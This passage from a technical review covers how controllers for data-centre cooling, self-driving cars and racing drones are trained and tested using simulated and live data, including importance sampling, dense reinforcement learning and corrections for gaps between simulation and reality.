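| DCVerse | 3.08% and 4.09% | whole cooling system | standard rules | digital twin |

The choice of which equipment to count can change which controller appears to save more. In one of the rooms that Zhan's team controlled, the learned controller cut the air-cooling units' energy use from 4.32 to 3.40 kilowatt-hours for every 100 used by the servers, a saving of 0.92 kilowatt-hours, or 21%. If the whole cooling system, including chillers and pumps, used 40 kilowatt-hours for every 100 used by the servers, the same reduction would be only 2.3%. That is less than the 4.09% from DCVerse, although only Zhan's team tested its controller on real equipment.

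The old controllers differ too. A learned controller will seem better if it replaces a badly tuned one, and Luo and colleagues tuned their old controller before comparing it with the learned one. Climate and equipment also affect how much energy anyone can save. Meta's outdoor-air system can use cool weather in ways that a room of chilled-water units can't, and a plant running near its maximum capacity leaves little to optimise.

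*AI cooling optimization* (2026), a note from Uptime Institute, an advisory organisation for data-centre operators, warns that savings reported across the industry aren't always directly comparable and may be a poor guide to what operators can achieve at their own sites. The best-known figure is still the reduction of up to 40% in cooling energy that Google reported in 2016.

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) covers 28 studies of control methods for cooling and computing workloads. Of these, 18 used only simulations or replayed records, and five included tests on real equipment. The studies differed so much in their baselines and in which equipment they counted that their reported savings can't be used to rank the methods. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the exact counts are uncertain.

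To compare the data sources fairly, engineers would need to run controllers trained on live data, stored records and simulated conditions in the same plant, alternating between them as Luo and colleagues did. A three-month trial might still not show whether training on simulated outliers helps, because it could easily pass without a real outlier. Engineers would therefore also have to create safe faults, such as switching off one of several fans on a testbed, and measure how each controller responds.

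## Self-driving cars: simulating rare dangers and correcting for their frequency

Cooling engineers can safely create a fault by switching off a fan, but developers of self-driving cars cannot safely stage real collisions. They simulate dangerous traffic instead, and make it far more common in the simulator than on the road. This supplies enough examples to learn from, but it also makes the controller overestimate how often danger occurs, so the car may brake unnecessarily.

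### Why ordinary driving teaches little about crashes

A self-driving car as safe as a human driver would drive about 100 million miles per fatal crash, according to Liu and Feng (2022) in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. In a later version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that dangerous examples are not only scarce but also obscured by ordinary data.

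Their argument starts from how a neural network learns. At each training step, every sample in a batch suggests a small change to the network's parameters, and the training program applies the average:

$$\tilde\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i,$$

where $Y_i$ is the change that sample $i$ suggests. Suppose that only a fraction $\rho$ of the samples are safety-critical, and that the suggestions from all the others average out to zero. Those other samples then add noise but no information. Liu and Feng prove that setting their suggestions to zero leaves the expected average unchanged and cuts its variance to at most $\rho$ times the original. If one sample in a million is critical, the variance falls at least a millionfold.

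The proof also assumes that ordinary and critical samples would change the network's weights by similar amounts. This is plausible when the weights are still random, but later in training the ordinary samples should produce smaller changes because the network already handles them, so the real gain is probably smaller then. A car that still has to learn to stay in its lane can also learn from uneventful driving. The theorem better fits Liu and Feng's own example, in which virtual cars learn to cause crashes and learn almost nothing from uneventful traffic.

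Liu and Feng put the limit of standard remedies for unbalanced data at about a thousand ordinary samples for each rare one, but the ratio in safety-critical driving tasks often exceeds a million. The imbalance gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer failures to learn from.

### Correcting for artificial danger

In this example with invented numbers, a car often passes a hidden driveway. Once in 100,000 passes, another car pulls out too late to avoid a collision unless the first car has already braked. A collision carries a penalty of 10,000. Braking beforehand carries a penalty of 1 and always prevents the collision. Not braking carries an average penalty of 10,000/100,000 = 0.1 per pass, which is less than 1, so it is the better choice.

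To give the controller enough examples, engineers might make a car pull out in 10% of simulated passes. Not braking then appears to cost 1,000, so the controller learns to brake at every driveway. *Importance sampling* removes this error by multiplying each outcome by its importance weight $w$:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,c(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Here $c$ is the cost, $p$ the real probability and $q$ the probability in the simulator. The hazard gets a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001, which brings the average cost back to 0.1.

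The weight is only as accurate as the real-world probability used to calculate it. If a new supermarket has made the driveway busier and a car now pulls out once in 5,000 passes, the expected penalty for not braking is 2, and the self-driving car should brake. Engineers can't learn the new rate from the simulator, because they chose how often the hazard appears in it.

| Real frequency | Weight on the hazard | Learned cost of not braking | Learned action |
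|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | none | 1,000 | brake (wrong) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | drive on (right) |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.0001, out of date | 0.1 | drive on (wrong) |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.002 | 2 | brake (right) |

The frequency has to come from live data, but estimating it takes less data than learning the whole task from live driving. Over 100,000 recorded passes, a fleet should encounter about 20 cars pulling out at the higher rate and one at the lower rate. It can count every such car, including those that caused no collision. Braking is worthwhile when cars pull out on more than 1 in 10,000 passes, but 100,000 passes aren't enough to reliably distinguish rates close to that threshold, such as 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 11,000.

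Weighted oversampling gives the same average as natural sampling, but with much less noise. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of natural samples needed to estimate a probability $\mu$ with relative error $\epsilon$ as $(1-\mu)/(\mu\epsilon^2)$. For a 10% error, the driveway example needs about 10 million passes. If the hazard appears in 10% of passes and is weighted correctly, 900 passes are enough. For a failure probability of one in a billion, natural sampling would need 100 billion samples to reach the same 10% error.

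### Hazards the car can see coming

The driveway case is difficult because a dangerous pass looks the same as a safe one until it is too late. Often, though, the car gets a warning, such as the vehicle ahead braking hard. Driving on might then lead to a collision 90% of the time, for an average penalty of 9,000. Simulating this situation a thousand times more often doesn't change the 90%, so braking remains the best action with or without weights.

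Oversampling visible hazards creates only an input shift, while oversampling hidden hazards changes $P(s' \mid s,a)$ and so creates an artificial dynamics shift. If the network can fit each situation separately, weights are essential only for hidden hazards.

If the simulator makes the vehicle ahead brake hard too often, the controller will overestimate the danger of ordinary motorway driving and may learn to keep far too long a distance, even when no hazard is visible. One way to avoid this is to start simulations when the brake lights come on and let later events occur at their natural rates. The controller can then practise on many emergencies without learning to expect them too often.

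### Using weights inside reinforcement learning

*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), a study of computer networks, comes closest to the driveway example, where braking accepts a small, certain loss to avoid a rare, large one. It trains a controller that decides where to run a mobile user's software as the user moves between base stations. Servers occasionally fail, and keeping a backup copy elsewhere takes up storage but prevents a large loss when they do.

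The simulator makes failures more common according to how much they matter. If failures account for a tenth of the expected cost in some state, they make up about a tenth of the simulated steps from it. The learning rule then corrects each target with the weight:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,w\,(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)) - Q(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $w$ is the real probability of what happened, either a server failure or no failure, divided by its probability in the simulation. Siew and colleagues prove that the simplest version of this rule, which stores a separate value for every state and action, converges to the best policy for the real failure rate. In their simulations, ordinary Q-learning left the system inadequately prepared for failures, which led to high costs when they happened.

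The method needs the real failure rate in every state as an input. A network operator might get it from maintenance records. For a self-driving car, the rate at which other drivers do something reckless varies by street, hour and weather, so estimating it is a large task in itself.

### When a crash needs many unlikely steps

Most crashes involve a sequence of events, and the sequence's weight is the product of the weights at each step, so it can become extremely small or large. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) encountered this problem in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* when they tested an automated braking system in the CARLA driving simulator. The car follows 15 metres behind another at 70 kilometres per hour and must brake when the leading car does. It crashes if its camera system fails to detect the leading car for too long.

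Because simulated camera images look unlike real ones, Innes and Ramamoorthy didn't feed them to the detector. They trained a small network to predict whether the real detector would notice a vehicle, given its type, position, angle and how much of it was hidden. They then estimated the probability of a crash in several ways:

| Sampling method | Runs with a crash | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
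| Natural | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Simple oversampling | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Simple oversampling, more runs | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive oversampling | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Simple oversampling produced many crashes, but through extremely improbable series of missed detections. It hardly ever produced the likelier crashes, which contribute most of the real crash probability. Running it ten times as long raised the estimate about 18,000-fold, a clear sign that it hadn't settled. The adaptive method produced much more probable crashes. It ran 100 simulations, found those that came closest to a crash, adjusted the sampling to make similar runs more common, and repeated this ten times.

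Even 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is hard to believe for a real car, because the simulation treats detector failures in different frames as independent, given the vehicle's type, position and so on. In an example from Innes and Ramamoorthy, a detector that is right 99% of the time misses 20 frames in a row with probability 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But a detector that misses an oddly painted lorry in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If it missed just one vehicle in a million in every frame, the crash probability would be close to one in a million. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their model leaves out influences such as weather and reflections, which could cause such repeated errors.

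Drawing some of the samples from natural conditions prevents a few samples with enormous weights from dominating the result. Corso and colleagues note that it puts an upper limit on the variance. If half the samples are natural and the weights account for both halves, no weight can exceed 2. Mixing in natural samples doesn't help, however, if the model of the detector is wrong.

### Dense reinforcement learning

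Engineers also need a way to find the dangerous sequences. Traffic involves many road users, each making decisions several times a second, and random changes to their behaviour seldom produce a plausible near-collision. *Dense reinforcement learning*, which Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023, finds these sequences by training virtual drivers around the self-driving car under test. The virtual drivers learn when a dangerous manoeuvre would be most informative for the test, while the car keeps its existing controller.

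Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, set out the procedure for a simplified version without neural networks. Feng is one of them. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the chance of a crash from each state, using a *surrogate*, a simple model of how the tested car drives.
2. Start simulations in the critical states, those from which a crash is possible.
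3. Remove the uncritical states from each simulated drive and join up the critical ones that remain.
4. Pass the reward for a crash back along this shortened sequence.

If a ten-minute drive has 6,000 steps and only 20 are critical, the learner updates its estimates at those 20 and ignores the rest. The "dense" in the method's name refers to this selection, which applies Liu and Feng's theorem directly, since the ignored steps would have added only noise.

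The estimates then determine how the virtual drivers behave. Let $\phi(a \mid s)$ be the natural probability of a manoeuvre and $Q(s,a)$ the chance of a crash after it. The best probability for testing is

$$\psi(a \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,a)\,\phi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} Q(s,a')\,\phi(a' \mid s)}.$$

Suppose a driver in the next lane cuts in once in 1,000 times, and 10% of cut-ins lead to a crash. When the driver stays in lane, the chance of a crash is 1 in 100,000. Cutting in contributes about ten times as much to the total risk as staying in lane, so the virtual driver cuts in 91% of the time. Each cut-in gets a weight of 0.001/0.91, or about 0.0011, to correct for the higher frequency. At uncritical moments the virtual drivers behave naturally and need no correction, which keeps the product of weights from becoming extreme over a long drive.

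For the road tests, a real car drove on a closed track while its software responded to virtual traffic as if it were real. University of Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes tests on urban streets at Mcity, the university's test site in Ann Arbor, and on a highway track in nearby Ypsilanti. This setup tests the car's steering and brakes without putting anyone in the path of a reckless driver, but it can't test how well the car's cameras would recognise that driver.

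The university reports that the method cut the required test miles by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, although the university's headline gives a factor of 1,000. Feng, Liu and colleagues reported a range of 1,000 to 100,000. The reduction is in the driving needed to estimate a crash rate, so it doesn't mean the car became safer.

### What the surrogate leaves out

The speed-up depends on the surrogate making roughly the same mistakes as the real car. If the real car is unsafe in a situation that the surrogate handles well, the virtual drivers will rarely create that situation. Yang and colleagues show that the test may then underestimate the crash rate. Weights can't correct this, because they only adjust events that the test has sampled.

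Yang and colleagues' remedy combines several surrogates, so that a weakness in the real controller is more likely to appear in at least one of them. As the controller is tested, the method gives more weight to the surrogates whose predicted crash probabilities best match the results. In simulated overtaking, it needed fewer tests than methods based on natural traffic or a single surrogate. It could still miss a flaw that none of the surrogates share.

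Other methods learn the dangerous behaviour while the test is running. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats everything outside the controller as an opponent that learns to cause failures, and uses weights to recover the natural failure rate. In a small grid world, the method needed 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for natural sampling. That is 35 times fewer episodes, but only nine times fewer time steps. Failures in this task occurred about four times in 1,000, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work for events as rare as a fatal crash.

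### From testing a car to training one

A test result such as crashes per million miles is meaningless unless the test scenes are correctly weighted by how often they occur in real driving. Unweighted scenes can still improve a controller during training, as long as the hazards are visible, but training on dangerous scenes causes other problems.

Henry Liu uses the term *seesaw problem* for what happens when engineers train the car to handle one failure and a different one appears. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports on a study that addresses this problem by training on near misses as well as crashes. Near misses were about 1,000 times as common as crashes in the simulated tests, so they add a lot of data. Liu and Feng had pointed out in 2022 that near misses also provide examples of manoeuvres that worked, whereas crashes show only what to avoid. A controller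 trained only on crashes therefore gets many penalties and few examples of success.

According to University of Michigan Engineering, the approach improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at Mcity. The university's account doesn't include a definition of the measure or a baseline. If it means 90% fewer crashes than the same controller had before further training, part of the gain could come from extra training of any kind. Comparing training on near misses plus crashes with training on an equal number of crashes alone would isolate the effect of the near misses.

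Another approach trains the car against an adversary that disturbs it. If the adversary can strike at any moment, the car becomes too cautious, as it does with the unweighted hazard at the driveway. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) limits how much the adversary can interfere, so it has to save its attacks for the moments when they are most likely to cause a collision. The driving controller learns to balance safety against efficient driving. The limit makes attacks sparse, as real dangers are, but it doesn't estimate how often those dangers occur, so engineers would still need traffic data to set it realistically.

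### AutoScale: letting test results choose the training scenes

Test results can also guide the choice of training data. In *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *AutoScale*, which finds the kinds of scene a controller handles badly and adds similar synthetic scenes to the controller's training set. Because the controllers learn by imitation, the results are evidence about mixing data but not about reinforcement learning, which Ruan and colleagues leave to future work.

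Ruan and colleagues started with about 85,000 real scenes and a pool of 384,000 synthetic ones, of which they set aside 20,000 for evaluation. The software that made the synthetic scenes reconstructs recorded streets in three dimensions, moves the vehicles along new paths, and renders what the cameras would have seen. AutoScale always keeps all the real data and adds either 50,000 or 100,000 synthetic scenes, which then make up 37% or 54% of the total.

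A neural network first turns each scene into a list of numbers that describes the road, the traffic and the car's path, and AutoScale sorts the scenes into 64 clusters. It trains the controller on real data, scores it on the evaluation scenes, and ranks each candidate scene $x_j$ by its resemblance to an evaluation scene $x_i$ that went badly:

$$\text{priority} = (1+\alpha)\,(1-\bar s_i)\,\cos(v_i, v_j).$$

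The score $\bar s_i$ runs from 0 to 1, the cosine measures how similar the two scenes are, and $\alpha$ is the predicted benefit of adding data to that cluster. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and a similarity of 0.9, a candidate gets a priority of 1.08 if the scene it resembles has a score of 0.2, but only 0.135 if that score is 0.9. AutoScale adds the candidates with the highest priority, retrains the controller and evaluates it again. After the first round, it also uses the earlier results to predict which clusters would gain most from more data. The process takes five rounds.

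Ruan and colleagues tested two driving networks on *navhard*, a set of difficult scenes from the NavSim benchmark. Higher scores are better:

| Synthetic scenes added | Simulated share | TransFuser | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 24.4 | 27.5 |
| 50,000 chosen by AutoScale | 37% | 31.5 | 32.4 |
| 100,000 chosen by AutoScale | 54% | **33.3** | **33.5** |
| 147,000, unselected | 63% | 29.8 | 30.4 |
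| 237,000, unselected | 74% | 30.2 | 32.6 |

The unselected sets contain different kinds of synthetic driving, so the table can't show the effect of the share alone. When trained with 50,000 synthetic scenes, DiffusionDrive scored 29.5 if the scenes were drawn evenly from the pool and 32.4 if AutoScale chose them. Adding the evenly drawn scenes brought 2.0 points, and AutoScale's selection brought another 2.9. With two selection methods borrowed from language models and robotics, DiffusionDrive scored 30.9 and 31.0.

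The advantage nearly vanished on *navtest*, a larger set of 12,146 real scenes. DiffusionDrive scored 84.2 with real data alone and 85.9 with either 100,000 selected scenes or 237,000 unselected ones. Selection still reduced the amount of data needed, but AutoScale has to train and evaluate the controller repeatedly to select scenes, which uses some of the computing time that the smaller dataset saves.

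Only 244 of the navhard scenes are real. The other 4,164 are synthetic, as are the scenes that guide the selection, and both groups were made with the same general rendering technique as the training pool. Some of the gain over the real-data controllers could come from familiarity with rendered images, since those controllers had never trained on them. But the evenly drawn set contained as many rendered images as AutoScale's, so familiarity can't easily explain the 2.9 points.

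The total score also doesn't show a trade-off between avoiding collisions and comfort. In the synthetic part of navhard, DiffusionDrive's score for avoiding collisions rose from 80.1 to 87.8 with 50,000 selected scenes, but only to 83.4 with 100,000. Its score for comfort over successive plans fell from 72.8 to 42.1 with 50,000 scenes and to 46.1 with 100,000. All the synthetic sets reduced comfort in this part of navhard, so the drop probably comes more from the synthetic driving than from AutoScale's selection.

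### What Waymo says about generated scenes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published an early result on adding reinforcement learning to imitation. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues trained a controller on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving. The training objective rewarded copying human drivers and penalised collisions and leaving the road. In simulation, the controller had 38% fewer failures in the most difficult scenes than one trained by imitation alone. Imitation alone was already good in easy scenes, which the recordings covered well.

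Those scenes came from real drives. In February 2026 Waymo presented a generative simulator, the Waymo World Model, that can also produce camera and laser-scanner data for situations its cars have rarely recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The announcement included examples but no comparison between controllers trained with and without simulated scenes like these. Waymo hasn't published how much reinforcement learning contributes to the controller in its current taxis.

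Realistic pictures aren't enough for this purpose. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of ways to improve driving networks after their initial training, points out that many generative models work with pixels or sensor readings. Training also needs feedback on whether the car was safe, made progress and obeyed the rules. A generated tornado can look convincing while the cars in it respond wrongly to braking. The survey also finds that developers still mostly use such feedback once, as a fixed dataset, and suggests turning it into a continuing loop. AutoScale is a small step toward such a loop, although its feedback comes from simulation, not from cars in service.

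### Two failures on public roads

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing and stop signs extended. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 violations since the start of the school year. Waymo told the regulator that it had updated the software by 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering just over 3,000 vehicles. But the district reported at least five violations after the update, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

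A wrong estimate of how often cars meet stopped school buses probably didn't cause the violations, because a stopped bus is visible and the law prescribes the response. The car may have failed to recognise the bus's signals, or recognised them and applied the wrong rule. Simulated buses could help with either fault, but only if they reproduce the conditions that caused it. Violations continued after the update, so the first correction didn't cover every case, which resembles Liu's seesaw problem. Waymo doesn't say in its public account whether reinforcement learning shaped the faulty behaviour.

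The second failure came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco and Waymo taxis stopped in the streets, adding to the congestion. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited too long for an answer. Waymo suspended the service, and then said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

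Simulating one car at one dark junction would probably have missed this problem, since each car could handle the junction if it got a quick answer. Treating the requests as independent would have missed it too, just as treating camera frames as independent gave Innes and Ramamoorthy such a tiny crash probability. A power cut affects every junction at once, so a useful simulation has to include the whole fleet and the limited number of people who answer its requests. Waymo hasn't disclosed what role, if any, reinforcement learning played in the decision to ask for help.

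## Drones: correcting the simulator with measured flight errors

Importance weights can correct how often an event happens in a simulator, but not errors in how the simulator models the event. Racing drones are very sensitive to these errors because, at 80 kilometres an hour, a small mistake about position or thrust is enough to make them hit a gate. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, used real flights to measure their simulator's errors, added those errors to the simulator, and trained the controller further in it. Their system, *Swift*, learned only from simulated samples, which is a simulated share of 100% in the terms of the mixed loss. Live data affected the controller only through the changes to the simulator.

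### How Swift flies

Human pilots race small four-rotor drones by watching video from an onboard camera. Swift's course had seven square gates in a space 30 by 30 metres and 8 metres high. A race was three laps of 75 metres each.

Software on the drone first estimates its position, speed and orientation from camera images and motion sensors. This estimate drifts at high speed, partly because the images blur. To limit the drift, the software uses a neural network to find the corners of the gates in the images, then compares them with a map of the course.

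A second, much smaller network is the reinforcement-learning controller. It receives 31 numbers: the estimated state, the relative positions of the next gate's corners, and its own previous action. A hundred times a second, it outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates, the same commands a human pilot gives. Training rewards the controller for making progress towards the next gate, keeping that gate in view and giving smooth commands, and penalises it for crashing.

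### Measuring and adding the errors

Kaufmann and colleagues trained the controller in four steps:

1. Train a first version in the uncorrected simulator for 100 million steps, which takes 50 minutes on one workstation.
2. Fly it on the real course for about 50 seconds in total. Cameras around the hall (a *motion-capture* system) measure the drone's true position and supply it to the controller, while the drone records its own estimates.
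3. Compare the recordings with the simulator's predictions and fit one correction for motion and another for perception.
4. Train the controller for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

The motion correction adds a missing acceleration to the one that the physics equations predict:

$$a = a_{\text{physics}} + a_{\text{res}}(s, c).$$

Here $s$ is the drone's state and $c$ is the commanded thrust. The simulator finds $a_{\text{res}}$ by averaging the errors from the five recorded moments most similar to the present one. For example, if the equations predict an upward acceleration of 20 m/s² and the drone fell short by an average of 1 m/s² in those five moments, the simulator uses 19 m/s².

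Perception errors needed a different model because they varied from run to run, while the motion errors mostly repeated. Kaufmann and colleagues used *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that give an average error for each state and a range of likely errors around it. They fitted nine of these models, covering position, velocity and orientation, and drew random error curves from them during training.

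Each curve changes smoothly, so if the drone's estimate is 20 centimetres too far left, it will probably still be too far left a moment later. Independent errors at each step would partly cancel out and make the task too easy.

This method needs little live data. At 100 decisions a second, the last training stage covers about 56 hours of simulated flight, and 50 seconds of real flight provide the data to correct all of it. If those 50 seconds had been pooled with the simulated data instead, they would have made up only 0.025% of the total. The learning algorithm also trains only on data from the current controller, so it couldn't simply have reused recordings of an earlier version.

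However, Swift relied on more flight data than the 50 seconds used for the corrections. The uncorrected simulator already used aerodynamic coefficients fitted to flights on the same course, and Kaufmann and colleagues don't say how long those flights lasted. Their simulator also had much more built-in physics than DeepThermal's, which learned entirely from plant records, so there was less left to correct.

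### Twenty-five races against champions

Three champion pilots practised on the course for a week and then raced Swift, using drones of the same weight, shape and power.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift also had the fastest race, at 17.47 seconds against Vanover's 17.96. With only 25 races, the 95% margin of error on its 60% win rate is about 19 percentage points, so the races show that Swift was at the champions' level but not that it was better. Some of its advantages were unrelated to training. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for an expert pilot, and it had motion sensors, while the pilots had only video. But its camera was slower, taking 30 images a second compared with 120 for theirs.

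Swift lost ten races. It collided with the opponent in four, hit a gate in four, and was slower in two. The controller receives no information about the other drone, so it can't avoid the opponent. It also can't slow down to protect a lead the way human pilots do.

Kaufmann and colleagues name two further weaknesses. Human pilots can crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still works, but Swift was not trained to recover from a crash. Its perception software also relies on the course looking as it did during data collection, so a change of lighting can make the system fail. The researchers suggest collecting images and perception errors under more varied conditions.

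### Did the corrections make the difference?

To test the corrections, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift in simulation with three controllers that lacked them. One learned in an idealised simulator with perfect position data, and another in a randomly varied version of that simulator. The third followed the fastest path a planner could compute in advance. All three completed the course under ideal conditions, and the planned path gave the best lap time. With realistic aerodynamics, realistic perception errors or both, none of them completed a lap. Swift completed the course every time and was only slightly slower.

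Swift was the only controller with real flight data, so Kaufmann and colleagues ran a fairer test in which all the controllers could use the same model of perception errors. The others got further round the course than before, but only Swift completed it reliably.

These tests still favour Swift, because the simulated perception errors came from the same model it had trained on. They show that training on particular errors prepares a controller for those errors, but they don't test whether the model matches reality. The best evidence that it does is the hundreds of real laps Swift flew with its onboard sensors. Kaufmann and colleagues don't report any real flights in which an uncorrected controller used those sensors.

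In the step 2 flights, the first version of the controller flew the real course without either correction, as long as motion capture supplied the drone's true position. This partial comparison suggests that the perception correction mattered more than the motion correction, at least once the simulator had good aerodynamics.

Retraining also changes how the drone flies, so it could enter states where nobody had measured the errors (a policy-induced shift). To check for this, Kaufmann and colleagues measured the errors again with the corrected controller and retrained it a second time. In simulation, the lap time changed by about 0.02 seconds and the distance from the gate centres by about 9 centimetres, so one round of correction was evidently enough for this course.

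### Racing without motion capture

Swift's method needs a hall fitted with tracking cameras. At a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organisers supplied the drones, set the course and banned all external tracking, so the teams couldn't measure their drones' true positions. The winning team, from Delft University of Technology, relied on *domain randomisation* instead. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe its system in *MonoRace*.

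Domain randomisation changes the simulator's parameters at random during training, so that one controller has to cope with many slightly different drones. The controller maximises its average performance over all of them:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\pi;\xi)\big],$$

where $\xi$ stands for parameters such as drag and motor strength, and $p(\xi)$ is the range that the engineers choose. Nobody has to measure the simulator's exact errors, but the real drone should fall within the range or close to it.

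This tolerance can make a drone fly slower than it needs to. Suppose a drone flying at 20 m/s can accelerate sideways at 40 m/s². Its tightest turn has a radius of $v^2/a$ = 10 metres. If the motors might be 30% weaker, the acceleration could be only 28 m/s², and the drone would have to slow to 16.7 m/s to make the same turn. A controller that can't detect whether the motors are weak has to take the turn at the lower speed to be safe, even when they are strong.

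Bahnam and colleagues trained six controllers with different settings and named each after its fastest two-lap time in real flight, in seconds. The slowest, M23, trained with most parameters varying by 50% and completed 88% of its 43 flights. M17 trained with most parameters varying by 40% and completed five of seven. The fastest, M16, trained with ranges of 15% to 50%. These results fit the expected trade-off, but the controllers differed in their rewards and other settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomisation.

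The Delft drone beat three human world champions in the knockout tournament. The results list no finishing time for the champions in those races, or for either drone in the final, so crashes probably decided much of the outcome. But the Delft drone was also faster. It finished the first two rounds in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the three pilots' best time in their other races was 19.71 seconds. Its top speed was about 100 kilometres an hour.

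Kaufmann and colleagues' randomised controller couldn't complete a lap under realistic conditions, but the Delft team's randomised controller won this race. These results don't really conflict, because the earlier controller learned in variations of an idealised simulator, while the Delft simulator included the main aerodynamic and motor effects. The Delft drone also had its own software for estimating position. Neither team raced a randomised controller against one with measured corrections on the same real drone, so it's unclear which method is better.

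### What randomisation left out

Bahnam and colleagues found that simulated lap times predicted real ones well but simulated crash rates didn't. All six controllers completed around 90% of their simulated runs. Some of the real crashes were caused by errors in the drone's position estimate, which the simulator didn't reproduce accurately. Swift's perception correction was meant to add this kind of error to the simulation.

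In one example, hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times gravity, which made its readings and the position estimate badly wrong. M17 crashed in two of four flights for this reason. The team then replaced such readings with the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone, and M17 completed its next three flights. Seven flights are too few to prove that the change worked, but when the team replayed a recorded crash with the new method, the estimated path correctly led into the gate.

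The team did use live data to correct the drone's perception. The camera sat on a flexible mount, and crashes and repairs often changed its angle. Afterward, they flew a lap with one of the safer controllers and searched for the camera angles that made the expected outlines of the gates best match those in the images. In a test that started with each angle two degrees off, 40 attempts raised the overlap from 0.64 to 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. The method works without motion capture but requires gates of known shape and size. *SkyDreamer* (2025), which describes a drone controller that learns directly from camera images, lists that requirement and the reliance on an accurate map of the course among MonoRace's limitations.

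Like Swift, the Delft drone couldn't detect other drones, and it came third in a four-drone race in 2025 after flying into one of them. At the next championship, in January 2026, the Delft team won the multi-drone race, while TII Racing, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, flew the fastest autonomous lap at 12.03 seconds, according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026). *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat TII Racing's drone in a best-of-nine final after the drone made a mistake. These results depend on cameras, software and tactics as well as training, so they can't be used to rank training methods.

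### An octorotor that faced the wrong way

Randomisation also can't help with a difference between the simulator and reality that nobody thought to vary. *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2024) reports such a difference for an eight-rotor drone weighing about 10 kilograms. A conventional controller flew it between waypoints. Every half second, a reinforcement-learning controller adjusted the target velocity by up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction to counteract the wind. It had trained in simulation with random winds and flight directions.

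Coursey and colleagues flew a real drone five times, four times along an E-shaped path and once along a longer, winding path. They estimated the wind from how the drone drifted while holding its altitude, then simulated the same flights with that wind.

| | E-shaped, real | E-shaped, simulated | Winding, real | Winding, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from path | 1.18 m | 0.49 m | 1.29 m | 0.54 m |
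| Largest distance from path | 4.62 m | 2.00 m | 4.99 m | 2.04 m |
| Time more than 2 m away | 15.9% | 0% | 20.7% | 0.2% |

The real drone strayed more than twice as far from the path on average. It always stayed within 5 metres of the path on either side, which Coursey and colleagues suggest may be safe enough for some uses. On the winding path, however, it came within about a centimetre of that limit.

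To find the cause, Coursey and colleagues compared the distribution of each measurement in real and simulated flight, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance that Memento uses. The drone's heading stood out because it had always faced north in simulation, but the real autopilot turned it towards each waypoint. They also trained a neural network to reconstruct simulated measurements and applied it to the real flights. The network's errors were largest when the drone faced south, opposite to its heading in simulation, and fell sharply when they left out the heading.

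This explains much of the difference in the measurements, but it may not explain the larger distance from the path. The drone didn't stray much further when flying south, and Coursey and colleagues didn't repeat the flights with a fixed heading. The real autopilot also differed from the simulated one in other ways. Still, they found a mistake that engineers can fix directly by changing either the simulator or the autopilot setting. A fitted correction like Swift's might have hidden the mistake by treating it as part of the drone's normal behaviour.

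### Adapting while the robot runs

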